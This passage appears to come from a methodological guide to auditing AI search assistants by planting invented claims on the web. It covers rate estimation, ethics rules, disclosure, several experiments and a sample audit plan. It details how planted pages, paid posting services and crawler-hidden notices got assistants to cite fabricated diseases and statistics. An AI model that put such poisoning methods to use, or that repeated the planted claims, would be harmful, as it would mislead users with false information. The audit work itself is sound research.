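| What changed | Reference questions, search off | Old reference pages | Unpublished claims | Web search for the markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | Usual variation | Usual variation | Usual variation | Nothing new |
| Model or setting | Results shift | May shift, if the model writes different queries | May shift, if it guesses more | Nothing new |
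| Search index | No shift | Results shift | No shift | Pages may appear or disappear |
| New web content | No shift | No shift | No shift, unless the claims leaked | New pages or copies |

These patterns are clues to the cause but don't prove it, because several causes can operate at once. A new model may also write worse search queries, which would look like a changed index in any product that hides its searches. ChatGPT sends a record of its searches to the browser, which helps to distinguish worse queries from a changed index.

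The age of the planted pages can also affect the results. If an auditor publishes 60 claims in March and asks about them again in June, a different result could come from a change in the assistant or from the pages being three months older. To separate these effects, the auditor can divide the claims at random into batches and publish a new batch for each round. Suppose the March batch had an endorsement rate of 30 percent after 25 days and 20 percent by June. If the June batch also reaches 30 percent after 25 days, the March batch's decline is probably due to the age of its pages. If the June batch reaches only 20 percent, the assistant or its search system has probably changed.

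This comparison needs many claims. In the data-void experiment, treating each of the 56 claims as one observation gave a margin of error of about 8.7 percentage points. If two batches each had 56 claims and the same variation, the margin on the difference between them would be 8.7 × √2, or about 12 points, so a fall from 30 to 20 percent could be chance. Asking about the same claims in both rounds usually gives a smaller margin, because it removes differences between claims. A good audit keeps some old claims and adds new ones.

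### Fifteen days of citations, and a deletion

Liu and colleagues planted 27 articles on nine publishing platforms, covering three topics on each. The topics were the invented Cactus Gravity Protocol, the debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers, and an invented ergonomic keyboard. The team asked ten AI search products the same questions every day for 15 days, and deleted all the articles after collecting the answers for day 11.

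The products took from one day to more than five to produce their first citations. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, cited the invented protocol on the first day and reached 34 citations a day by day 10. Citations by ChatGPT and Baidu's Wenxin built up more slowly, on days 3 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen never cited the protocol, but cited articles on both other topics on the first day. A test of only one topic could therefore have made Qwen look either immune or unusually quick to respond.

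Citations fell after the deletion but did not stop. Citations for the programmer debate had stopped by day 12, but Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the protocol on days 12 to 15, and several other products continued to cite some of the deleted material. Citations for the keyboard came from Qwen before the deletion and from Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao afterwards.

Old copies in a cache or search index could explain this. Stored copies can last that long in other products. When Chen, Canini and colleagues asked Anthropic's system about popular homepages, 7 percent of its answers came from copies more than a week old. Deleting a planted page therefore doesn't immediately end users' exposure to it. The experiment ended four days after the deletion, so it can't show how long the citations would have lasted.

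It also can't show how much of the fall in citations came from deleting the articles. Citations had been rising and falling before day 11, and the researchers left no articles online for comparison. If they had deleted a random half and left the rest up for a few more days, they could have separated the effect of deletion from ordinary variation.

### Two rates from the same 176 answers

In the first seven days, 176 of the 1,004 answers (17.5 percent) cited one of the articles. Liu and colleagues also calculated rates counting only answers from the day a product first cited an article on a given topic. This leaves 375 answers across the three topics, and the same 176 make up 46.9 percent of them.

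The higher rate leaves out the days before a product first cited the articles. It also leaves out 16 of the 30 combinations of product and topic, because those never produced a citation. These exclusions can greatly raise a single product's rate. Yuanbao's rate for the invented protocol was 100 percent, based on five answers. The team asked five questions per topic each day, so this was one day's results. Over the whole week, Yuanbao's rate would have been about 14 percent.

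Counting from the first citation also biases the rate upward, because the first day counted always includes a citation. Suppose many products each cite an article in 2 percent of their answers from the start, and an auditor asks each product five questions a day for a week. If the auditor counts each product's answers only from the day of its first citation, the combined rate will be about 6 percent. Starting the count the day after the first citation would remove this bias.

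Liu and colleagues warn readers not to compare the two kinds of rate directly. The 17.5 percent describes what people would have seen if they had asked these questions throughout the first week. The 46.9 percent is closer to what happens after a product has found the articles, though only for the products that did. An auditor should report both rates and the time to first citation, and should describe products without a citation as "not cited within seven days", because they might have cited the articles later.

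### Ten more topics

Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with the ten invented subjects, including the aroma storage box. They published three posts about each and asked the ten products three questions every day for a week. Every subject except the box produced a citation or a marker within seven days.

The team counted a topic as a success if at least one of its 210 answers contained a citation or marker. A much stricter rule would have given the same nine successes, because each of those topics had citations in at least 22 percent of its answers.

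Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4 percent cited a post and 28.8 percent contained a marker. The published margin of error gives a range of 30.4 to 34.4 percent for citations, but that calculation assumes every answer is independent. Citation rates for individual topics ranged from 0 to 58 percent. Treating each topic as one observation gives a wider range, from about 21 to 44 percent.

The increase from 17.5 to 32.4 percent does not show that the products became easier to influence, because the test also changed. The second test left out a real debate that already had plenty of coverage, used only invented subjects, and used the three publishing platforms that had worked best in the first test. The Cactus Gravity Protocol is a fairer comparison. Articles about it were cited in 37 to 42 percent of all first-week answers on that topic, depending on how the missing answers were distributed. That is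 within the range for the new topics. The replication therefore supports the finding that planted posts often reach answers about invented subjects, at least when the same team repeats the test soon afterward.

### Waiting for stable answers

Guerra and colleagues wanted to measure the assistants' answers after they had settled. Within two days, Google had indexed the pages on their established site and the new pages they had submitted, but crawlers associated with AI companies did not reach the established site until ten days after launch. The team then began asking its questions every day. It had decided in advance to take its main results from a day when, for each of the three assistants, more than 80 percent of the claims had the same outcome as in the previous run. That happened 25 days after launch, when the figure was 86 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 82 percent for Sonar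 Pro.

The rule stopped the researchers from choosing the day with the most striking rate and gave assistants with slower search systems time to find the pages. However, claims that never appear make the answers look more stable. None of the 15 pages on the unsubmitted sites appeared in the final answers. If they were also absent from the previous run, stability among the other 41 claims was just over 80 percent for ChatGPT and Gemini and 76 percent for Sonar Pro.

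Two similar days in a row also can't rule out slow drift. The longer record is somewhat reassuring, because 66 to 77 percent of claims kept the same outcome throughout the last five days. If a different random group of claims had changed each day at the final day's rate, only about half would have stayed the same. So the same claims were probably switching back and forth, which suggests chance more than drift. Waiting longer would not remove that kind of variation.

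The rule's main drawback is that it ignores early exposure. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask about a false story for its first five days, and ten people a day ask for the next 20. If the assistant repeats the story in 10 percent of its answers at first and 40 percent later, it gives 500 false answers in the first period and 80 in the second. A test on day 25 would measure the 40 percent rate, which produced only 80 of the 580 false answers. This matters especially for stories about recent events, which had the highest success rate in the experiment.

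The auditor can avoid the problem by collecting answers starting on the first day and publishing the full series. A rate measured after the answers settle is still useful for comparing products, as long as the auditor specifies the measurement day, or the rule for choosing it, in advance.

### When the test becomes news

A famous demonstration is almost impossible to repeat. When Gizmodo tried the hot-dog question after the BBC report, Google's AI Overview no longer named Germain. After further prompting, it described a "misinformation case" in which an AI system had wrongly named a journalist as champion. ChatGPT, when pressed for real information, described the claim as fake and linked to Germain's page and to later posts about the experiment.

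Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had caught on. They may have, but the news coverage could have produced the same answers without any change to the products. The web now contained a correction, so the question was no longer in a data void. The second test measured how the assistants handled a well-known hoax, which is weak evidence of how they would handle a new one.

Academic publication causes the same problem. The paper by Guerra and colleagues lists all 56 claims, and the team has put the planted pages in a public archive. Anyone who planted those claims again would have to allow for both. If a company trained a later model on auditors' questions, that could also spread the claims. Guerra and colleagues turned off the ChatGPT setting that allows such training.

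An auditor who plans several rounds should invent all the claims at the beginning, assign them to rounds at random and keep the later ones private. After news coverage of the first round, the auditor can use the new claims to test whether the assistants have become more cautious in general. If the assistants repeat only the publicized claims less often, the coverage is the more likely explanation. The auditor should also record the date of the first coverage and report answers from before and after it separately.

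### What another team can reproduce

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), researchers who tried to repeat earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations had to keep changing their code as the platform changed. They also report that earlier teams had released too little material and that findings did not stay valid for long. Audits of AI assistants face the same difficulties. Reproducing an audit can mean rerunning the analysis, repeating the protocol or getting the same rate, and each requires different records.

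| Aim | What stays the same | What to archive |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis | The collected answers | Full answers with times and links, every score, excluded answers and the reasons, code and software versions |
| Repeat the protocol | The method, with new claims | Rules for inventing claims, page templates, question templates, account settings, schedule, scoring guide |
| Get the same rate | The method and, as far as possible, the product and the web | Displayed model names, search queries, copies of retrieved pages, answers to reference questions, server logs, dated web searches for the markers |

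Rerunning the analysis should give the same number, even years later. Chen, Zaharia and Zou released their prompts and the models' answers, so anyone can still check the fall from 84.0 to 51.1 percent without access to either version of GPT-4. Checking this way can expose mistakes in the calculation, but it can't show whether other questions would have given a different result.

Repeating the protocol tests whether the finding extends beyond the original claims. Liu and colleagues did this with their ten new topics, although they changed the number of posts and questions. Other teams would find it harder, because the researchers are withholding their article templates to avoid helping people manipulate assistants.

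Another team should expect the same rate only if the product and the web have stayed much the same. A different rate doesn't prove that the first team made a mistake. If the reference questions also give different results, the product has probably changed. If they don't, the two teams should look for differences in their claims, pages and scoring. Liu and colleagues expect their own percentages and product rankings to drift while citations stay concentrated on a small number of websites, a prediction that only later rounds can test.

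The scoring can also drift if the auditor scores answers with a language model that its maker later updates. To check for this, the auditor can rescore a fixed set of old answers in every round. Using an open model with a fixed version avoids the problem. Replicate, a company that hosts such models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents and keeps older versions available, so a later team can use the same scorer.

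## Planting falsehoods responsibly

Every round of a live audit puts new falsehoods on the web, where people who never agreed to take part may open a planted page by chance or get the invented claim from an assistant. The auditor doesn't know who these people are, so it can't ask for their consent beforehand or correct the mistake with them afterwards.

Labelling the page as false changes what the test measures. An assistant that ignores a page headed "everything below is invented" has shown only that it can read a warning, and people who plant pages for profit don't include one. Germain even added a statement that his hot-dog ranking was not satire, which, according to Futurism, seemed to work.

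A label also warns visitors to the page, but people who read only the assistant's answer will see it only if the assistant includes it. An auditor can add the label after collecting the last answer so that it can't affect the results, but this doesn't protect people who read the false claim earlier. To study the effect of labels, the auditor can randomly choose which page in each matched pair carries one.

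### The Menlo Report and ethics boards

Security researchers met a similar problem when they began to run experiments on networks that strangers were using. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, offers ethical principles for such work. It takes three from the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of American rules for research on people, and adds one about law and the public interest:

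- Respect for persons: researchers should seek informed consent from participants, and should also consider people whom the work affects without studying them.
- Beneficence: researchers should assess possible harms and benefits systematically, avoid causing harm and reduce the risks that remain.
- Justice: one group should not bear the risks while others get the benefits.
- Respect for law and public interest: researchers should check the law, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

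Because strangers can't consent to a planted page, the auditor has to keep any harm to them so small that few would object if they found out. Justice also affects the choice of claim, because a false claim about a diabetes supplement would put the risk on people with diabetes, while everyone who uses assistants would benefit from the findings. The auditor has to wait until the answers are collected to disclose the planted claims, since announcing them earlier would spoil the test.

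A university ethics board may decide that an audit using planted falsehoods does not need its review. US federal rules define a human subject as a living person whom a researcher collects information about through interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. In an audit with sock puppets, the auditor's own accounts ask the questions and software writes the answers, so the data contain no information about any person. Strangers who might be misled are not human subjects under this definition because the auditor never studies them. Other countries have different rules. A board would probably want to review an audit that recruits real users to ask the questions.

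An audit can cause harm even if an ethics board decides that it is not research on people. Many journalists and marketing firms have no ethics board. Any auditor can still ask someone outside the team to read every claim before publication and give that person the power to reject it.

### An invented eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania. Its symptoms included sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids, supposedly caused by using computer screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, she had the idea while teaching students where language models get their training data. The invented disease would leave a trail showing how information moves through these systems.

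In early 2024 the team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, a website for studies that have not been through peer review. The papers were full of signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the listed funders included the Lord of the Rings. At least one paper stated outright that it was made up.

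Chatbots still presented the disease as real. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, but others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, so a person with a real eye complaint could have received the invented diagnosis without having heard of it.

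Some scientists, apparently without reading the preprints, also cited them in their own papers. Osmanovic Thunström had taken ethics advice on the project. The preprint server removed both preprints in April 2026, about two years after they appeared.

The obvious jokes in the papers strengthened the test. A reader who got as far as the acknowledgements could hardly have believed the papers, so the test exposed a lack of basic checks by both chatbots and scientists. If the papers had been convincing, the chatbots' makers could have replied that a careful doctor would have believed them too. The test also showed that a false claim can gain authority when it is presented as a scientific paper, which a hot-dog ranking on a personal website could not show. Alex Ruani, who studies misinformation at University College London, told Nature that the case was "a master class on how mis- and disinformation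 operates".

But the jokes protected only people who opened the papers. The chatbots told users about the disease but left out the jokes, such as the mention of the Starship Enterprise. Some causes of sore, itchy eyes need treatment, and someone who blamed a screen might have put off seeing a doctor. We don't know whether this happened, because the team had no way of counting the people who got the diagnosis.

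The citations are a further problem because each one gives a fake paper more standing. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to a suspected paper mill, a business that sells dubious studies. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited them. Those papers were meant to pass as genuine, so they probably spread further than a paper by a "lying loser" would, but they show where a fake medical study can end up if nobody catches it.

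The test was easier to justify in 2024, when few people knew this could happen, than it would be now. Another invented disease would carry the same risks and teach us much less. Measuring an endorsement rate would require planting many such diseases, which would multiply the risk to patients. An auditor who needs figures on medical claims can insert false claims into controlled search results that no patient will see.

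### A website of invented statistics

In March 2026 Metehan Yesilyurt, who researches GEO, launched StateGlobe, a website that looked like a commercial statistics service. In *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (2026), he explains that a language model wrote one page for each combination of 200 countries and 300 topics, such as marketing budgets and web technology. Each page had five statistics, which nobody checked.

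Yesilyurt's descriptions of the site changed between its launch and October, when he reported what had become of it:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 60,000 pages | About 50,000 pages, plus 15,000 list articles added later |
| Time to generate | Under 30 minutes | One day |
| Model | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1 |
| Cost | About $20, including the web address | About $50 |

The October column is based on *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026), an outside report on the experiment. The added articles might explain the higher cost, but not the other differences.

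It is also unclear how false the numbers were. Yesilyurt writes in *Publish stats, get cited* (2026) that every one was fake, but he says in his launch post that the prompt asked for 2026 projections based on industry trends. An unchecked projection may happen to be close to the truth, so nobody can tell readers which numbers are wrong. An auditor who invents a festival or a fuel-tank protocol can at least tell readers afterwards that it doesn't exist.

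#### How far the numbers spread

Seven months after the launch, more than 330 other domains linked to the site, including those of Shopify, DHL and Bluehost. Yesilyurt writes in *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026) that his numbers had reached an academic paper, an investment note from Qatar's largest financial group, an Indian business publication and a research report by a Canadian influencer community. He calls this citation laundering. A number passes from a web page to an AI assistant's answer and then into a report, and he writes that "every citation made it look more trustworthy".

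ChatGPT's page-reading program had also fetched the site's pages about 72,000 times in the previous 30 days, or 2,400 times a day. Yesilyurt acknowledges that none of the people asking those questions had agreed to take part in his experiment, and that he had not planned for this. Not every fetch puts an invented number into an answer, but if one in a hundred did, 24 answers a day would contain one.

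Deleting the site would not necessarily undo the damage. OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, made more than 29,000 requests in the site's first 12 hours online. If OpenAI trained a model on those pages, the model could repeat the numbers after the site was gone.

#### A notice that crawlers could not read

Yesilyurt put a notice on the homepage explaining that the site was an AI-generated experiment. He encoded the notice so that a browser would display it but a crawler that didn't run scripts would receive an empty box. He didn't want GPTBot to read the notice and discount the content. To check, he requested the page under GPTBot's name and confirmed that the text was missing.

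This method informs visitors without giving the test away, but the notice was on the homepage, and an assistant's link usually leads to the page with the number. Readers who didn't click a link couldn't have seen it at all. An auditor who uses such a notice should put it on every planted page and shouldn't count it as protection for people who read only the answers. Cornelißen reports that the site is still online and now carries a notice.

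#### The commercial interest

Yesilyurt works for Peec AI, a company that serves businesses that want to appear in AI answers. His October article on the company's blog presents the experiment as a tactic in its title and ends with advice on preparing real statistics for language models. Peec AI benefits if readers believe that publishing the right pages changes what ChatGPT writes. Cornelißen points out that Yesilyurt used traffic data from his own tools, looked only at ChatGPT, and didn't identify the academic paper or the investment note clearly enough for others to check them.

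The numbers about the spread may still be right. Yesilyurt warns readers not to publish fake content, and he was frank about a failure he could have kept quiet. But his employer's interest is a reason to want the citing documents named, especially since they are the most serious part of the story.

Bixonimania and StateGlobe carried different kinds of risk. For bixonimania, Osmanovic Thunström's team published four items about a sensitive subject and filled the papers with jokes. For StateGlobe, Yesilyurt published tens of thousands of dull, believable numbers on subjects where a single error seldom hurts anyone, but in a form that people like to copy into slides and reports. The size of his site added little to its value as a measurement, because he had no fixed set of questions, no baseline and no count of answers without his numbers. Guerra and colleagues estimated a success rate from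 only 56 pages. An auditor should calculate how many false claims the planned margin of error requires and publish no more than that.

### Choosing claims that can do little harm

Liu and colleagues, who designed their study with reference to the Menlo Report, planted nothing about health, investments and loans, politics and elections, or public safety and emergencies, and nothing aimed at children, patients or people in crisis. They also kept visas, safety, and legal and medical matters out of their travel articles. They did not impersonate real people, and they gave invented institutions names that clearly belonged to nobody.

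Guerra and colleagues instead allowed claims about health, law and politics, and had the team vote on each one. This let them see how assistants handled conspiracy theories, which Liu and colleagues could not do. But it relies heavily on the judgement of a few people who want the study to go ahead. A claim that governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas could feed existing beliefs, even if this version of the story is new. Banning whole subjects is cruder, but it is harder for researchers to talk themselves out of, so it is the better default for live tests.

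A list of forbidden subjects will still miss some harms. One of Liu and colleagues' travel articles mentioned oil pollution. Travel was an allowed subject, but a false report like that could keep some visitors away from a small resort. For each claim, the auditor should therefore ask who would lose money, health or reputation if people believed it. If that would be a real person, business or place, the claim needs to change.

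Researchers can make an exception for real people who consent to being named. Germain listed only journalists who had given him permission, including Drew Harwell of the *Washington Post*, according to BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026). Their consent did not cover readers, so the claim still had to be harmless to everyone else.

### Limiting reach and stopping in time

The number of false answers that strangers receive depends on how many of them ask a relevant question each day (*q*), how often the assistant endorses the claim (*s*), and how many days the claim stays in its answers (*d*):

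expected false answers to strangers = *q* × *s* × *d*.

If an assistant endorses a false claim in 30 percent of its answers for 30 days, the claim will reach about 18 strangers if two a day ask about the subject, and 45,000 if 5,000 a day ask. Halving the length of the test would halve either number, while choosing the obscure subject cuts the total by a factor of 2,500. An invented name is safer still, because almost nobody has a reason to ask about it.

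Broad questions are harder to test ethically because strangers already ask them and could receive the planted falsehood in an answer. An auditor can instead ask a broad question about a narrow subject, such as what to see at a small, invented food fair. For a question as common as which supplements are safe, a controlled test is the only responsible choice.

#### A stopping rule

Monitoring is of little use unless the auditor has decided beforehand what would end the test. A rule might require the auditor to withdraw a claim within a day if any of these happens:

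- A news outlet, academic paper or company website repeats it as fact.
- Someone reports having acted on it.
- The server log shows more than 20 page requests from assistants in a day at times when the auditor was asking no questions.

The threshold of 20 is an example, and the auditor should set it after seeing how much background traffic a new page gets. StateGlobe's 2,400 fetches a day would have exceeded any sensible limit. Yesilyurt had built a public dashboard of visits to the site, so he could have noticed the growth, but he had no rule that required him to act on it. The log can reveal that a claim is spreading, but a low count doesn't rule out spread, because assistants also answer from stored copies. The auditor therefore also needs to search for the markers on other sites.

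Withdrawing a claim early can distort the results, because the claims that spread are often those that assistants endorse most. Dropping them from the analysis would make the endorsement rate too low. The answers collected before the withdrawal should stay in the data, and the plan should specify how to treat the missing days.

#### Removal and later checks

Liu and colleagues logged every post they controlled, recording its platform, address and publication time, what they did to remove it and when, and whether it was still accessible. They deleted these posts within four weeks of the end of each phase. If a post was still online and they could edit it, they added a visible disclaimer. They also watched for other people citing or resharing the material, and after the cleanup they asked all ten products about the topics again.

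Those later checks matter because assistants can keep citing a page after it is deleted. They also need repeating, since a claim that is absent from answers one week may come back when a company releases a model trained on the page. Testing each major release with search switched off would help catch this.

Replacing a planted page with a correction is sometimes a better first step than deleting it. If copies exist on other sites, deleting the original leaves them as the only sources, with nothing to contradict the false claim. An auditor who controls the site can instead keep the page at the same address and replace its text with a short statement that the claim was invented for a test, repeating the invented names. Assistants that fetch the page again will then find the correction. After news coverage of the hot-dog test, ChatGPT began to describe Germain's title as fake, which suggests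 that a correction can reach assistants' answers. Once the copies are gone, the auditor can delete the page.

### What harmless claims leave unmeasured

People worry about planted pages mainly because of medicine, money and elections. A careful live audit avoids all three, so its results may not carry over to them. In SearchGEO, a chain of false citations worked far more often for consumer technology than for finance, and in the data-void experiment, invented news stories appeared in answers more often than conspiracy theories did. Companies may also have trained their models to take more care with sensitive subjects. The endorsement rate for invented food fairs could therefore greatly overestimate the rate for false claims about vaccines.

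It could also be too low in some cases. Bixonimania was a medical subject, and because the disease did not exist, no reliable page contradicted it.

Auditors can estimate how often a live assistant would endorse false medical claims without planting any on the web. One way is to test harmless and medical falsehoods side by side in controlled search results. Suppose a model endorses the medical ones a quarter as often. If the live rate for harmless claims is 20 percent, the auditor might estimate a live rate of 5 percent for medical ones. This assumes that planted pages appear in live search results equally often for both subjects, which is unlikely where hospitals and health agencies have already published a great deal. It also assumes that the live product behaves like the model in the laboratory. The 5 percent is therefore a rough estimate, and the auditor should report it separately from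 the measured rate.

For political topics, the auditor can use falsehoods that others have already spread, as NPR and NewsGuard did. Publishing the results could still have drawn attention to the claims, but by then NewsGuard had prepared a fact-check of each.

A live test can also include claims that touch on a sensitive subject but have no practical consequences. For example, an auditor might invent a name for a hospital's prize-winning rose garden. The page would use medical vocabulary and might have to compete with medical sites, but nobody would change a treatment because of it. This would show whether the subject alone makes an assistant more careful, but not how it handles requests for advice, where most of the danger lies.

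### Thirteen posts for $14

Auditors lose much of their control when someone else plants the falsehood. To find out whether a paid GEO service could get an invented claim into AI answers, Liu and colleagues approached a Chinese provider that advertised openly, posing as researchers who wanted more attention for a recent publication. The provider offered a self-service package for $70 and a managed one for $140 a year, but they chose its $14 option, which aimed posts at a single AI product.

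The invented subject was an imaging technique called PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography. Its markers included a resolution of 0.37 micrometres and a cooling rate of 0.83°C per minute. Before the purchase, the researchers checked ten AI products and three search engines and found almost no sign of it.

The researchers paid at 18:16. By 18:44 the provider had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms, from accounts that had previously posted about unrelated commercial subjects. At 19:44 ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the markers. The researchers opened the posts and questioned Doubao themselves instead of relying on the provider's report. This is solid evidence that such a service can work within an hour and a half of payment, but we can't tell from one purchase how often it works.

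The researchers couldn't delete the posts or add a disclaimer because they didn't control the accounts. They asked the provider and the platforms to remove the posts and recorded which ones people could still reach. The subject was harmless, which limited the damage. If they had bought posts about a drug, they would have had no reliable way to withdraw them.

Even with a harmless subject, the purchase also meant deceiving a seller and paying a business whose methods the researchers consider a security risk. Neither problem seems serious for a $14 purchase, given the value of tracing a real service from payment to answer. A study of several hundred purchases would be harder to defend, because it would give the trade more money and leave thousands of posts online. An auditor who wants to study more providers could ask them to publish from accounts the auditor owns, or could make deletion part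 of the order and withhold some of the payment until the posts are removed. Either condition might make the provider suspicious. If the provider refuses both, the auditor should order only posts that could safely stay online forever.

### Telling the companies

Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the companies behind all ten products and recommended changes such as limiting how much an answer depends on one website. Six of the makers, including those of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI search, acknowledged the reports and indicated that they would consider the findings in future work.

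In ordinary software security, a researcher reports a flaw, the company fixes it, and the researcher then publishes the details. A planted page usually reveals a general weakness that no single fix will remove. The company can easily block the auditor's pages, however, which would make the product look safer without protecting anyone from other planted pages. The auditor should therefore collect all the answers before naming the pages, and should keep secret any claims reserved for later rounds. If the test reveals an immediate danger to people, the auditor should report it at once, even though this damages the measurement.

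Disclosure can also help with the cleanup. An auditor can give each company the addresses of the planted pages and ask it to delete its stored copies and keep the text out of training data. Outsiders can't do either of these things themselves.

Some disclosures can make later audits harder. When Guerra and colleagues warned OpenAI that someone could misuse the search record on ChatGPT's website, the company could have responded by removing it, and auditors need that record as evidence. A disclosure about such a feature should explain the feature's value to researchers as well as its risks.

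### Publishing methods that others could misuse

A paper that explains how to measure planted content also explains, to some degree, how to plant it. Liu and colleagues say they published anyway because companies already sell these methods, the measurements are more useful to defenders than to manipulators, and without those measurements researchers and policymakers couldn't judge how serious the problem is.

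There is good evidence that the trade exists. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers advertising GEO services, some from $29 a month. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide sellers filled a Reddit forum for biohackers with posts meant to influence AI answers. The argument that defenders gain more is harder to test. A manipulator can act on a paper the day it is published, while a company may take months to change its search system or do nothing.

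What researchers hold back varies a great deal:

| | Released | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Guerra and colleagues | Code and the planted pages | Nothing major |
| Chen and colleagues (SearchGEO) | Code, questions, answers and judgements | False pages, except for people who agree not to publish them online |
| Liu and colleagues | Results by platform, question list and markers | Article templates and publishing tools |
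| Yesilyurt | The whole project, as open source | Names of the paper and the investment note |

Withholding templates probably does little to slow manipulators. A cheap language model wrote all of StateGlobe's pages, and anyone can ask one for an article in a suitable style. The names of the platforms that each assistant prefers are more valuable, because finding them took thousands of citations. Liu and colleagues publish these names and accept that doing so could help manipulators. But companies and regulators can use the same names to decide where to look, and anyone can rediscover them by asking the assistants enough questions.

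Auditors can reasonably publish everything needed to check the result, including the questions, scoring rules, every answer and the final text of each planted page once it is offline. Tools that post automatically to many accounts can stay private, since nobody needs them to check the result. Teams that want to repeat the protocol can ask for them. If a platform has a weakness that its owner could fix within weeks, auditors can give the owner that time before disclosing the weakness.

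### Google's spam policy and the auditor's pages

In May 2026 Google changed the opening of its spam policies for Search. The new wording, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), defines spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Search into featuring content prominently. The definition now expressly includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google said it wanted to make clear that the policies cover all of Search, including AI Overviews and AI Mode.

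An auditor who publishes an invented claim to see whether AI Overviews repeats it comes close to fitting that description, and the new sentence contains no exception for research. Liu and colleagues tried to follow the rules of the platforms they used, but they ran their tests in March and April, before Google added the sentence. An auditor starting today could not assume that the same posts would be acceptable.

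Breaking Google's policy is not in itself illegal, but Google can rank the page lower or remove it from search results. It could also act against the whole site, so a university or newspaper should not put planted pages on its main domain. A separate site protects the institution's other pages, but the audit's findings then apply to that kind of site, not necessarily to the main domain.

An audit is much easier to defend if it publishes one page per claim, buys no links or posts, and removes everything on schedule, because it then shares little with spam except the false content. Thousands of generated pages look like ordinary spam whatever their purpose. Showing a notice to visitors but hiding it from crawlers adds another risk, since Google's policies also forbid cloaking, which means showing search engines something different from what visitors see.

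Asking Google for permission first would settle whether the study breaks its rules, but it would also let the company watch for the planted pages. The auditor could instead describe the study to Google without naming the claims or the site, or deposit a dated plan with an independent body that can later confirm what the auditor intended.

The analysis should also account for enforcement during the test. If Google's systems demote a planted page as spam, users are safer, and the lower placement rate is a genuine result. This may have happened to StateGlobe. Google indexed nearly all of it within a week, but its visibility collapsed after two Google updates, while ChatGPT kept fetching its pages. If an employee removes a page after learning about the audit, however, the result reflects how well the auditor kept the audit secret. Google notifies site owners in Search Console when its staff act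 against a site manually, so the auditor should save those notices and report the affected pages separately.

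## A complete audit plan with numbers

Germain's hot-dog test showed that assistants can repeat a planted ranking as fact. An audit could measure how often the consumer versions of three assistants do so within 30 days of publication. Nobody has run the illustrative plan below, and an auditor with a different budget would change many of its numbers.

### Registering the plan first

Auditors register an audit in advance by depositing a dated plan with an independent registry before they collect any data that will count toward the results. Psychologists adopted this practice because of growing evidence that many published findings were unreliable. In a large 2015 project, researchers repeated published studies and found statistically significant results in 36 percent of the repeats, compared with 97 percent of the original studies.

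*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that AI experiments need registration even more, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies. To illustrate, Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number sways a language model's estimates, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. The results ranged from a strong effect in one direction to a strong effect in the other, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing the combination.

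Vaccaro also quotes an objection from Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The reply is that cheap reruns make selective reporting easy. The case for registration is stronger for audits that use planted pages, because nobody can cheaply rerun one once its claims are public and the web has changed.

Registration can't stop someone from running the test first. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of how well language models check other people's work, discloses that its researchers computed one result a day before registering the analysis, in a document that said they had registered it first. They have since withdrawn that document. When a test uses planted pages, outsiders can compare the registration date with server logs and web archives.

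Publishing the list of claims early would plant them on the web, so the auditors can register the plan with a hash, a short code computed from the file of claims, and release the file when the audit ends. Anyone can then recompute the code to confirm that the file has not changed. The registration should also list all trial runs and their results, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) does for two early tests.

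### The plan in order

1. Population of claims: The audit covers harmless rankings that put an invented person first in an invented contest, such as the fastest napkin folders at a village fair that never took place. The auditors draft about 405 claims and keep 252, the same proportion that Guerra and colleagues kept. They drop any claim whose winner or markers already appear in answers or search results.
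2. Outcome: The main outcome is an answer that endorses the planted ranking without flagging it. Scorers record citations, markers and warnings separately. "Within 30 days" means the average rate over that period, not the chance of at least one endorsement.
3. Conditions: A computer randomly chooses 222 claims to publish and 30 to keep unpublished as controls. The published claims go on 37 small new websites, six to a site, and the auditors submit every page to Google. They use free accounts in one city, with memory off and search on automatic.
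4. Prompts: Someone who has not seen the pages writes three neutral questions about each claim. The questions name the contest but not the winner. Each assistant gets each question once, in random order and in a new chat.
5. Schedule: Each site publishes one page a week for six weeks, and five unpublished claims join each weekly batch. The auditors ask each assistant about a claim on one random day in each third of its 30 days. Collection takes 65 days, with about 21 questions per assistant a day at the busiest.
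6. Exclusions: The auditors exclude only technical failures that persist after one retry on the same day. Refusals and answers without a search stay in the denominator. If the auditors withdraw a claim for safety, they keep the answers already collected.
7. Analysis: Each assistant's rate is its endorsements divided by all its answers about published claims. The 95 percent interval comes from resampling whole sites, with all their pages and answers. If a company updates its model, the audit continues, because it measures the product that customers get.
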